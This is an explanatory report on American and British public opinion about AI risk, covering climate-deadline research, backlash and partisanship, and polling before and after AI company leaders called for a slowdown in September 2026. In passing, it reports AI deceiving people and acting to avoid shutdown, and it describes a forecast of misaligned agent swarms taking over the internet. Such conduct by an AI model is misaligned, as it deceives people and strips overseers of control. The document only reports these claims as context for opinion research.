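Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse studied more than 1,000 Americans to test whether climate deadlines make people fatalistic, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for acting on climate change, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and refuted it, and a control group read nothing. People who read about the deadline considered climate change more of a threat than the control group did, and more strongly supported making it a government priority.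 They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together, and Kohl found no sign that they had disengaged.

This is the best evidence that a near date needn't make people fatalistic, but the control group read nothing, so any article about climate change might have raised concern. The refutation did not significantly raise support for political action, but showing that the deadline article worked better would require comparing the two directly. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Rinscheid and Fesenfeld, 2021) reports the less encouraging conclusion in its title, based on experiments with 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States.

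More importantly, a climate deadline is a date by which people must act, so it implies that acting before then will help. This may be why Kohl's participants felt more capable after reading about one. An AI timeline gives the date when something will arrive, without indicating whether anyone can still do anything about it. "Companies may automate AI research by 2028" and "governments have until 2028 to make automated AI research safe" could rest on the same forecast, but only the second implies that action could help. AI warnings can also leave less time to act. Someone who heard in 2018 that the world had 12 years could imagine several elections and a new generation of power stations, while Amodei's September warning concerned what AI agents might be able to do within 6 to 12 months.

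### Expecting AI and wanting to regulate it

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025. It asked about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, 75% expected companies to develop it, and only 15% thought something would prevent this. Very few said it would never exist.

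Many people who expect expert-level AI still want it regulated. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 75% expected expert-level AI, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. At least 48% must therefore have both expected expert-level AI and wanted heavy regulation (75 + 73 − 100).

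The survey also tested people's knowledge of current AI. Those who scored higher were more certain that expert-level AI was coming and more cautious about it.

| Knowledge of what AI can already do | Expect expert-level AI | Expect something to prevent it | Want it proven safe first, or never developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 8% | 71% |
| Moderate | 74% | 16% | 58% |
| Low | 59% | 26% | 45% |

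If expecting AI made people resigned, the last column would probably show the opposite pattern. But participants got points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the score may partly measure alarm. The table can't show that learning about AI made anyone more cautious.

The survey gives less evidence on whether people expect a bad outcome. About two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That forecast is conditional, so it gives people a reason to demand safeguards. But around half of respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. At least one in six must have held both views, which together amount to expecting significant harm. These people come closest to fatalism, but Bryson Gillette doesn't report whether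 they supported regulation less than others did.

### Whether people think control is still possible

Pollsters in 2026 mostly asked what people want governments to do, not what they think governments can do. Ortutay and Sanders report that in October about 8 in 10 Americans considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but respondents could have said this without believing the government can do it.

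Confidence in the government is much lower. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 36% were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, compared with 39% in 2023. The article treats this as a decline, but if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The low confidence in both polls matters more than the difference between them.

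California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* includes the only direct question about human control, and 69% of respondents disagreed that people will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI. But the outlet polled its own readers, so the figure is almost no evidence of what the wider public thinks.

Low confidence hasn't stopped people from asking for more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Pessimists were the most likely to say so. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative wanted the government to do more, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. If pessimism about AI usually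 led to resignation, the gap would probably be smaller or even reversed.

Distrust of government could still make people pessimistic later, when they learn what regulation would involve. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* describes a group of citizens who studied climate policy together over an extended period. Many of them became more pessimistic about reaching net zero as they learned about the difficulties. The researchers suspect this was because participants believed only the state could reach net zero but didn't trust it to. The group was too small to test this statistically, but Americans who want the government to control AI and doubt that it can are in much the same position.

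The researchers who tested AI timelines and extinction headlines apparently did not ask participants whether they felt hopeless, so the effect of an insider forecast on fatalism remains unknown.

### Whether a very short timeline could make rules seem too late

A short timeline can make AI more frightening and a law less attractive at the same time. Suppose someone judges a rule by how much danger it would remove:

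benefit of the rule = chance of disaster × chance that the rule arrives in time × share of the danger it removes

In a hypothetical example, a reader sees a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance that a law will arrive in time to halve that risk. The reader would then expect the law to lower the risk by 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.5, or 4.5 percentage points. A forecast that AI will arrive within two years doubles the reader's estimate of disaster to 20% but cuts the chance that the law arrives in time to 30%. The expected reduction falls to 3 points, so the reader is more worried but has less reason to support the law. If the chance of the law arriving in time had fallen only to 60%, the expected reduction would have risen to 6 points.

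So support could fall for some rules and rise for others. Safety standards that take three years to write would lose much of their appeal, while an emergency power to halt a training run might gain support. If a survey covered only the standards, researchers would see support drop and might mistake a demand for stronger measures for fatalism. Bilén and colleagues were interested in this same choice between extreme policies and disengagement.

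Support for regulation shows little sign of a general collapse so far. Menon and Zhang's forecast of job losses by 2026 didn't detectably lower support for any policy, although their experiment was small. The Future of Life Institute found that 49% of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years and that only 12% opposed strong regulation. Even if all the opponents were among that 49%, about three-quarters of the group would still not have been opposed.

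But these people had arrived at their short timelines themselves, and may have had years to get used to the idea. Someone who hears for the first time, from an Anthropic researcher, that there may be only a year left could react differently. To find out, researchers would need to ask readers of such a forecast both whether they support a law and whether they think it would come in time.

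## Whether warnings provoke backlash or divide people by party

Some people who read that AI could kill everyone will turn against whoever told them, rather than worry or give up. Campaigners for AI regulation fear this reaction. They also fear that AI safety will divide people by party, as climate change did long ago in the United States.

People use "backlash" to mean three things, which need different evidence. A warning can make a person less worried, which only an experiment can show. Supporters of two parties can move further apart in opinion polls even if no warning has made anyone less worried. Companies or politicians who dislike regulation can also argue against the warnings.

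Researchers have rarely found that a message turns people against the view it promotes, on AI or any other topic. American liberals' and conservatives' views on AI have diverged since 2023, almost entirely because liberals became more worried. Opponents' arguments probably make warnings less persuasive, but most people who find those arguments convincing still want rules on AI.

### Why a warning might push someone away

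*Reactance* is resistance to a message that feels like an attempt to control what people think or do. It makes people angry, and they silently argue back. *Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence by whether you like the conclusion. Someone who dislikes government might search an AI warning for flaws they would overlook in a report praising AI. Softer wording might prevent reactance, but it won't do much about motivated reasoning if the message still concludes that the government should step in.

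Distrust can have the same effect without any anger or bias. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) studied *contrary updating*, in which a person's belief moves in the opposite direction from the evidence. They fitted people's answers about climate change to a Bayesian network, a model of how beliefs should affect one another under the rules of probability. They attribute contrary updating to a small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists and moved away from the scientific consensus when told about it.

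The same thing could happen with AI. Take a listener who sees a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that AI is seriously dangerous. This listener thinks that a company with a truly dangerous product would hide the fact, and would warn the public only 20% of the time. A company with a harmless product would exaggerate its power, and would issue warnings 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so

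odds of danger after the warning = 1/9 × 0.5 = 1/18

and the listener's belief in the danger falls from 10% to about 5%. Nothing is wrong with the reasoning, only perhaps with the view of companies it starts from.

### Climate messages and conservatives

Much of the evidence on reactance comes from studies of the "97% of climate scientists" message. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) traces the dispute over this message. In 2019, Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski found that it made people who doubted climate change feel more reactance, particularly if they were Republicans or independents. This reactance seemed in turn to lower the sceptics' support for climate policy.

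That result is an indirect effect, and Ma and her co-authors did not report the total effect on support, which could have the opposite sign. Suppose the message annoys a sceptic enough to lower their support by 2 points but informs them enough to raise it by 3. The indirect effect through reactance is negative, but the sceptic's support still rises by 1 point.

Van der Linden and his co-authors replied that consensus messages don't cause reactance, although conservatives in their data found the messages more manipulative than liberals did. In 2021, Chinn and Hart compared the two teams' designs and found reactance, mainly among Republicans. Van der Linden's team replied that the party difference was small.

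To see how this affects people's views of climate change, Rode and colleagues split the results of 20 American experiments by participants' politics. The effects below are in standard deviations, and the last column gives the range where a new experiment's effect would probably fall.

| Participants | Average effect on climate attitudes | 95% confidence interval | Likely range in a new experiment |
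|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.20 |
| Conservatives | 0.06 | −0.003 to 0.13 | −0.06 to 0.19 |

Conservatives moved in the same direction as liberals, but about half as far. The difference was not statistically significant, and Rode and colleagues acknowledge that 20 experiments gave them little power to detect one. They conclude that conservatives may resist the message, but that it doesn't backfire. That is a fair conclusion about the average effect, but the last column implies roughly a one-in-seven chance that a new experiment's true effect on conservatives would be below zero, so a particular message could still backfire.

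Research on other topics has also found little evidence of backfire. The idea became famous in 2010, when Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested 52 issues, chosen to be polarising, on more than 10,100 people and found no correction that backfired. Poynter (2016) describes an earlier version with 36 topics, which found one case, again on Iraq's weapons.

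In research described in Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), participants read misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. Conservatives' beliefs moved significantly towards the facts on 83% of issues, liberals' on 85% and moderates' on 96%.

Judging by these experiments, if an article reports that an Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction above 10%, conservatives will probably accept that the researcher said so. Wood and Porter did not test whether such a report would also lead conservatives to support a law.

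### Reactions to messages about AI

The best evidence on AI itself comes from the experiment in which Battiston and colleagues showed people in three countries a fictitious politician's statement on automation. Beforehand, they asked participants an open question about how AI and automation were affecting jobs.

The statements mainly persuaded people who had disagreed with them, whereas a backlash would have hardened those people's views. The optimistic statement lowered demand for government intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Part of this is probably a ceiling effect, but that can't explain why optimists moved towards a message they disagreed with. Participants' political ideology made no significant difference.

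However, reading a statement seemed to divide some groups in whether they chose optimistic or pessimistic petitions. These groups were people over 65, people who disliked technology and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. The researchers examined many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The statements were about jobs, and a warning of extinction sounds more extreme, so it could annoy people more.

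### The party gap on AI

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 20-point swing in the gap between the two groups came almost entirely from liberals, whose concern rose 19 points. The one-point drop among conservatives is well within sampling error.

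If AI warnings had turned conservatives against the idea of AI risk, the share of conservatives who were concerned should have fallen noticeably. It didn't, so the widening gap is not evidence of backlash, though some backlash could still have occurred. YouGov's headline figures combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned, so conservatives could have moved between those answers without changing the total. Some may have become more worried while others became less so, and some people may have changed whether they call themselves conservative. Most importantly, nobody knows what conservatives would have thought if AI insiders had kept quiet. Their concern might have dropped to 35% as chatbots became familiar, in which case the warnings worked, or risen to 55% along with liberals' concern, in which case the warnings backfired.

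Insider warnings may have little to do with the partisan gap. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, found that Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. It suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. One election can't establish this, but if it's true, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

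The divide also seems recent. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked whether AI made people more concerned than excited and found almost no difference between the parties. Travis M. of the research group Clearer Thinking reports that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern in data from October 2025, though conservatives worried slightly less about discrimination and inequality.

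By the autumn of 2026, the parties clearly differed about how worrying AI was. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found a large gap on the pace of development, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found an even larger one on whether AI's risks are "very serious". The parties were closer on rules in two surveys. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about compulsory testing of AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or medical treatment. A June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, reported in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, asked about a formal review of the most advanced models before release.

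| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Favour testing before use (Program for Public Consultation) | August 2025 | 81% | 84% |
| Favour formal review before release (Star-Telegram) | June 2026 | 76% | 64% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

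The questions differ too much to show exactly how the gap grew. But a Republican who doesn't think AI's risks are very serious can still want someone to test it, and many evidently do. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, only 9% of Americans opposed independent safety standards, even though respondents were told that the standards might slow development. Even if Republicans were only a quarter of adults and every opponent were a Republican, about 64% of Republicans would not oppose the standards.

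### Party leaders and party cues

People who know little about an issue often rely on a *party cue*, meaning they adopt the position of a party or politician they trust. AI may well be one of these issues. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, only 24% of the group that read no statement knew that language models work by making predictions. A president who takes a clear position could therefore change more minds than an AI researcher's forecast.

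Republican leaders have not given a clear signal. Donald Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" (Pew Research Center, 2026). According to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, the original version of his 2025 tax and spending bill would have barred states that regulated AI from receiving money from a $500 million fund for broadband and AI projects. The penalty would have applied for ten years. His administration also told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill.

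But the Utah bill came from his own party, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes Trump's attempts to override state AI laws and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights". Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, as saying that Republican voters mostly don't accept that having no regulation is best. In June 2026, Trump himself signed an order asking AI developers for voluntary measures. Loyal Republicans could therefore find a politician in their party who shares almost any position on AI rules.

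No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling randomly chosen people which party supports an AI safety law changes their own support for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closest. Some participants read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others read about Republican candidates, and the outcomes included support for an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI. This tests whether people excuse misconduct by their own party, not whether they adopt its position on regulation. In a group of 1,477 participants who on average liked the Republican Party and disliked the Democrats, 41% supported the halt.

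Without such an experiment, researchers can only guess how much a strong cue would matter. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and co-authors. People who thought AI would replace workers wanted restrictions, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt, and these beliefs already correlated with party preferences. Borwein and her co-authors expect politicians to exploit the divisions.

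An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gives a reason for doubt. According to Battiston and colleagues, candidates in that experiment who promised to protect workers gained fewer votes from automation and AI than from offshoring.

A safety law could also lose Republican support if it became known as a Democratic project, even if no Republican changed their mind about AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap was the smallest on any issue in the survey (on immigration, inflation and the economy it was 75 or 76 points), but it was much wider than the party gap on any specific AI rule. Americans largely agree on what the government should do about AI but disagree on who should do it. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In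 Labow's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### When opponents answer back

In most experiments, people see only one message. Outside a survey, someone who hears a warning about AI will also hear that AI will cure diseases, create jobs and save energy.

Brodeur and colleagues reported that good news about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation, but the result is weaker than their abstract suggests. Support for environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 42 in the control group, on a scale from −100 to 100. Good news lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Only the version attributed to a news outlet had a significant effect (−6.0 points), and only under a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. Bad news raised support by 5.4 points.

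Good news had a much larger effect on a different policy, raising support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, probably because the text was about making buildings more efficient. An industry campaign of this type might win public money for AI without much reducing the demand for rules.

Participants in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment each saw only one message, so it can't show what happens when people hear both sides. Battiston and colleagues came closer to testing this with a balanced statement that combined the hopes and fears from their optimistic and pessimistic statements. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 percentage points, almost exactly the sum of the pessimistic statement's effect (6.7) and the optimistic one's (−2.6). The optimistic claims seem to have offset about 40% of the warning's effect.

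Counter-messages may do more damage to activism. In the control group, 17% of people were willing to sign a petition to protect workers from AI. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.3 percentage points, or about one potential signatory in seven, while the pessimistic statement didn't significantly raise it. If this holds more generally, opponents can discourage some of a campaign's supporters more easily than the campaign can recruit new ones.

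The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave people a much fuller debate. Its 1,202 participants read and rated five arguments for testing AI programs before use and five against, in alternation. Experts from both sides had reviewed the texts. Between 59% and 69% of participants found each opposing argument convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for each supporting argument. At the end, 79% favoured the tests.

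For each opposing argument, at least six in ten of the people who found it convincing must therefore have favoured testing anyway. Republicans found all five opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did, yet supported the tests at least as strongly. Support was lower among independents, at 63%. They also found both sides' arguments less convincing than party supporters did, and nearly half had heard little or nothing about recent AI developments, so their lower support may reflect a lack of interest rather than opposition.

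Everyone read all ten arguments, so there was no comparison group, and support might have been 90% without the opposing ones. The results do show that people can find an argument against regulation convincing and still support regulation. The most convincing opposing argument was that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests, which 69% of respondents and 73% of Republicans found convincing. This fits the focus groups run by Engagious, where conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation".

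### The argument that China will win

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the campaign behind this idea, including an essay in which Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

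The argument could appeal to many Americans. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it important for the US to be the world leader in AI, by 54% to 34%, in Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey.

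Yet when pollsters make people choose between leadership and safety, most choose safety. TIME reported in 2024 that large majorities of voters were sceptical of racing China without rules. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans agreed than disagreed. Voters also wanted to slow China's AI development, so they still cared about the race.

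These polls are weaker evidence than they look, because they mention China in only a single sentence and a campaign would say more. An advertisement would describe what a Chinese victory might mean, without also reminding viewers that rules promote safety.

The one relevant experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, used persuasive texts. Everyone read an introduction saying that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning. Some people then read an article that urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a national security official. The article had little effect on their support for more military AI or more cooperation with China, perhaps because the introduction had already mentioned the race. Others read that the race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk, and their agreement with investing more in military AI fell by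 27%.

Musk had co-founded OpenAI, so this is close to a randomised test of an insider's warning. But his warning was about war, and it did little to raise support for cooperation, which GovAI said could include common safety standards. GovAI published the results in 2019, long before the race with China became a standard argument against AI safety laws.

People can also accept the argument about China and still favor international limits on AI. In Engagious' focus groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them wanted a binding international agreement. In Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60–64% of people found the arguments against a treaty banning autonomous weapons convincing, including the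 argument that such limits would help America's enemies. Even so, 74% supported the treaty, with almost no difference between the parties.

Insider forecasts could strengthen the argument that regulation would let China get ahead. Falling a year behind matters little if powerful AI is decades away, but if it will arrive in 2028, as some insiders expect, a year could decide which country gets it first. Someone who believes the forecast therefore has more reason to fear the delay that safety tests would cause, as well as more reason to want the tests, so a campaign that publicises short timelines also gives its opponents evidence.

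## Public opinion before and after AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026

On a single day in September 2026, the heads of America's leading AI companies said that AI development should slow down. This was probably the largest public disclosure of insiders' fears so far, and most Americans heard about it. The reply that China would win also reached a mass audience that month.

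Pollsters asked a few of the same questions earlier in 2026 and after AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September, and the answers changed little. This comparison can't show what opinion would have been without the leaders' warnings. Support for regulating AI was already so high that the warnings could not have raised it much. They could have had a larger effect on how much people cared about the issue, but AI still ranked low among voters' concerns.

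### What the company leaders said

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of Saturday 12 September. He argued for slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build the next generation of AI. He forecast that a swarm of agents about as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

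He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He didn't ask companies to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, although the details needed work.

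Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slowdown but did not repeat the forecast about the internet. Musk's three words could refer to the whole essay or only to its conclusion. The public therefore heard a near-consensus among company leaders on slowing down, but no consensus on a date or a probability of disaster.

Opponents responded almost as quickly. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, the call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

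### Why most of the polls can't show a change

Pollsters were quick to ask about AI in autumn 2026, but most of their questions were new or worded differently from earlier ones. Apparent trends between polls can therefore reflect differences in the questions rather than changes in opinion.

Comparing results from different polls can be badly misleading, as two Ipsos polls show. In the first, which ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said a positive one, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). A month later, 57% called AI bad for society in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Compared directly, the two results make it look as though another 18% of the country had turned against AI in a month.

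But 42% of people in the October poll called AI good for society, nearly four times the positive share in the September poll. Half of the people in the September poll chose neither the positive nor the negative answer, while almost everyone in the October poll chose one. Among people who took a side, the negative share was 78% in September and 58% in October. Someone could therefore use the same two polls to claim that AI had become more popular.

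Polls on the pace of AI differ just as much, and Hendrix lists the wording of five. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 16–18 September, 55% wanted AI companies to stop or slow down development, compared with 77% in a Quinnipiac poll of 24–27 September. Sampling error could explain about 4 points of that 22-point gap, but the wording is a likelier explanation. Quinnipiac's "stop" and "slow down" options both included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", and the CBS options did not. People seem more willing to stop or slow AI when the question gives a reason and a condition for resuming.

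Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. Estimating what changed in September, however, requires questions that pollsters asked in the same way before and after the leaders' call.

### What the repeated questions show

Reuters and Ipsos come closest to bracketing the announcement. In their August poll, 36% said AI was having a negative impact on society, so the September figure of 39% was a rise of 3 points. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the 95% margin of error on the change is

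1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.037

or nearly 4 points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point rise, the pollsters would have needed about 4,100 people each time.

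Reuters also describes 39% as the highest figure since the pollsters began asking the question in March. This is weak evidence of a real shift. If they asked every month, the latest of the seven readings would have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion only varied at random.

In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated a question from March on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. It found that 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which the pollsters call "little changed". Each poll has a margin of error of around 3.5 points, so the margin on the change between them is about 5 points. This rules out a large swing since March, but not a modest one.

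Of the questions asked both before and after the company leaders called for a slowdown, the closest to their request is whether AI is advancing too fast. In May, 71% of Americans thought it was (YouGov, 2026), and Hendrix reports the same share for 2–5 October. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the October poll covered registered voters and recorded 7% as "don't know", while the May answers add up to 100% without a "don't know" group. Excluding the "don't know" answers raises the October figure to 76% (71/93). The increase over those five months was therefore between zero and about 5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

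| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% in August | 39% in September | 3 points |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Asked in March | 53% in September | "Little changed" |
| AI is advancing too fast (YouGov) | 71% in May | 71% in October | 0 to 5 points |

The overall share who thought AI was advancing too fast held steady, but it rose from 77% to 82% among Democrats and fell from 68% to 59% among Republicans. Some Republicans may have followed Trump's lead, but the subgroups are small and the "don't know" answers could explain part of the fall.

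Worry about AI was growing long before the September 2026 warnings. In the United States, YouGov found during 2025 that more people feared AI would end the human race than in March of that year. Among American liberals, that fear rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, an average of roughly half a point a month. YouGov's own articles suggest a faster change. Its headline for an American poll of 18–21 September was that concerns were "rising quickly", and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out after the same week's warnings. But a poll taken after the warnings would have shown more worry than one from a year or two earlier even if Amodei had never written his essay.

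Concern was also already high in Britain. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, about the same as the 73% in Quinnipiac's American poll, taken two weeks after the essay.

### Where the warnings may have lost their effect

Lack of attention doesn't explain why these numbers changed so little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some of them were probably exaggerating, but few messages tested in a survey experiment could reach so many people outside it.

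Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This poll comes closest to measuring the insider-belief gap. There is no earlier poll to compare it with, so it can't show whether the gap narrowed in September, but it suggests that a large minority still doubted that these leaders were sincere or weren't sure.

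Many people may have learned nothing that made AI look more dangerous to them. In the same poll, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Evan Hubinger's estimate was "more than 10%", so someone who was almost certain and then adopted an insider's estimate like his should become less worried.

The wording of the repeated questions may matter even more. Reuters and Ipsos asked what AI is doing to society now, and Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives. Amodei's forecast was about what swarms of agents might be able to do in 6 to 12 months. Someone could believe this forecast and still say that AI isn't harming them today. The lack of change in answers to these two questions is therefore weak evidence that the warnings failed. A repeated question about the chance of a catastrophe within a few years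 would have been a fairer test.

### Why September was not a clean experiment

Even if one of these polls had shown a 10-point jump, it would be hard to say what caused it. Everyone could hear the news, so there was no control group.

Other events happened at about the same time. OpenAI's official report on the Hugging Face incident came out in late August, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before the essay. He had also worked at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. On the day of the essay, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the safety debate had broken into public consciousness that week, mainly because of Coxon's resignation.

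The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, if it is real, could come from any of these. In Engagious focus groups, the Hugging Face incident persuaded conservatives who had been unmoved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. If the wider public reacted the same way, the incident would have raised concern even without the executives' warnings, and it would be wrong to attribute the rise to the essay.

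Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz reports that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called the same day for a national law that could block unsafe models. Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

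A voter could support the company leaders' call for a slowdown without believing the forecast, reasoning that if even the companies want rules, the rules can't be very harmful. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad one. Nobody can tell how many of the 55% were persuaded by the danger, how many by the endorsements, and how many already held that view.

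Finally, the public also heard objections to the warnings from Trump, Sacks and others. A poll taken in late September therefore measured the net effect of the warnings and the objections, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a forecast. The net effect may be more useful to campaigners, since any forecast they publicise will also meet opposition.

Daily surveys could separate some of these events by showing whether opinion shifted after the resignation on 8 September or after the essay on 12 September, but they would need very large samples. With 200 respondents a day, comparing the week before an event with the week after gives a margin of error of almost 4 points, no better than that of the Reuters/Ipsos polls. Only about three days of answers fall between the resignation and the essay, so the margin for telling their effects apart would grow to nearly 6 points. An experiment that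 randomly assigned people to read about the forecast, the incident or the request would cost less and be much more informative.

### How much room was left for support to rise

In late September, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards and 9% opposed them. Support could therefore rise by at most 5 percentage points unless some opponents changed their minds.

The ceiling effect begins well before support reaches 100%. One way to picture it is to give each person a score for how much they like a rule. The scores follow a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point tells the pollster that they support the rule. Now suppose a message raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the amount by which Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised ratings of existential risk. The new level of support is

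new support = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old support) + 0.2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If support starts at 50%, many people are close to the dividing line, and the message carries 8 in every 100 across it. If support starts at 86%, most of the people who could easily cross have already done so, and only 4 in every 100 follow.

The table applies this formula to answers from September 2026.

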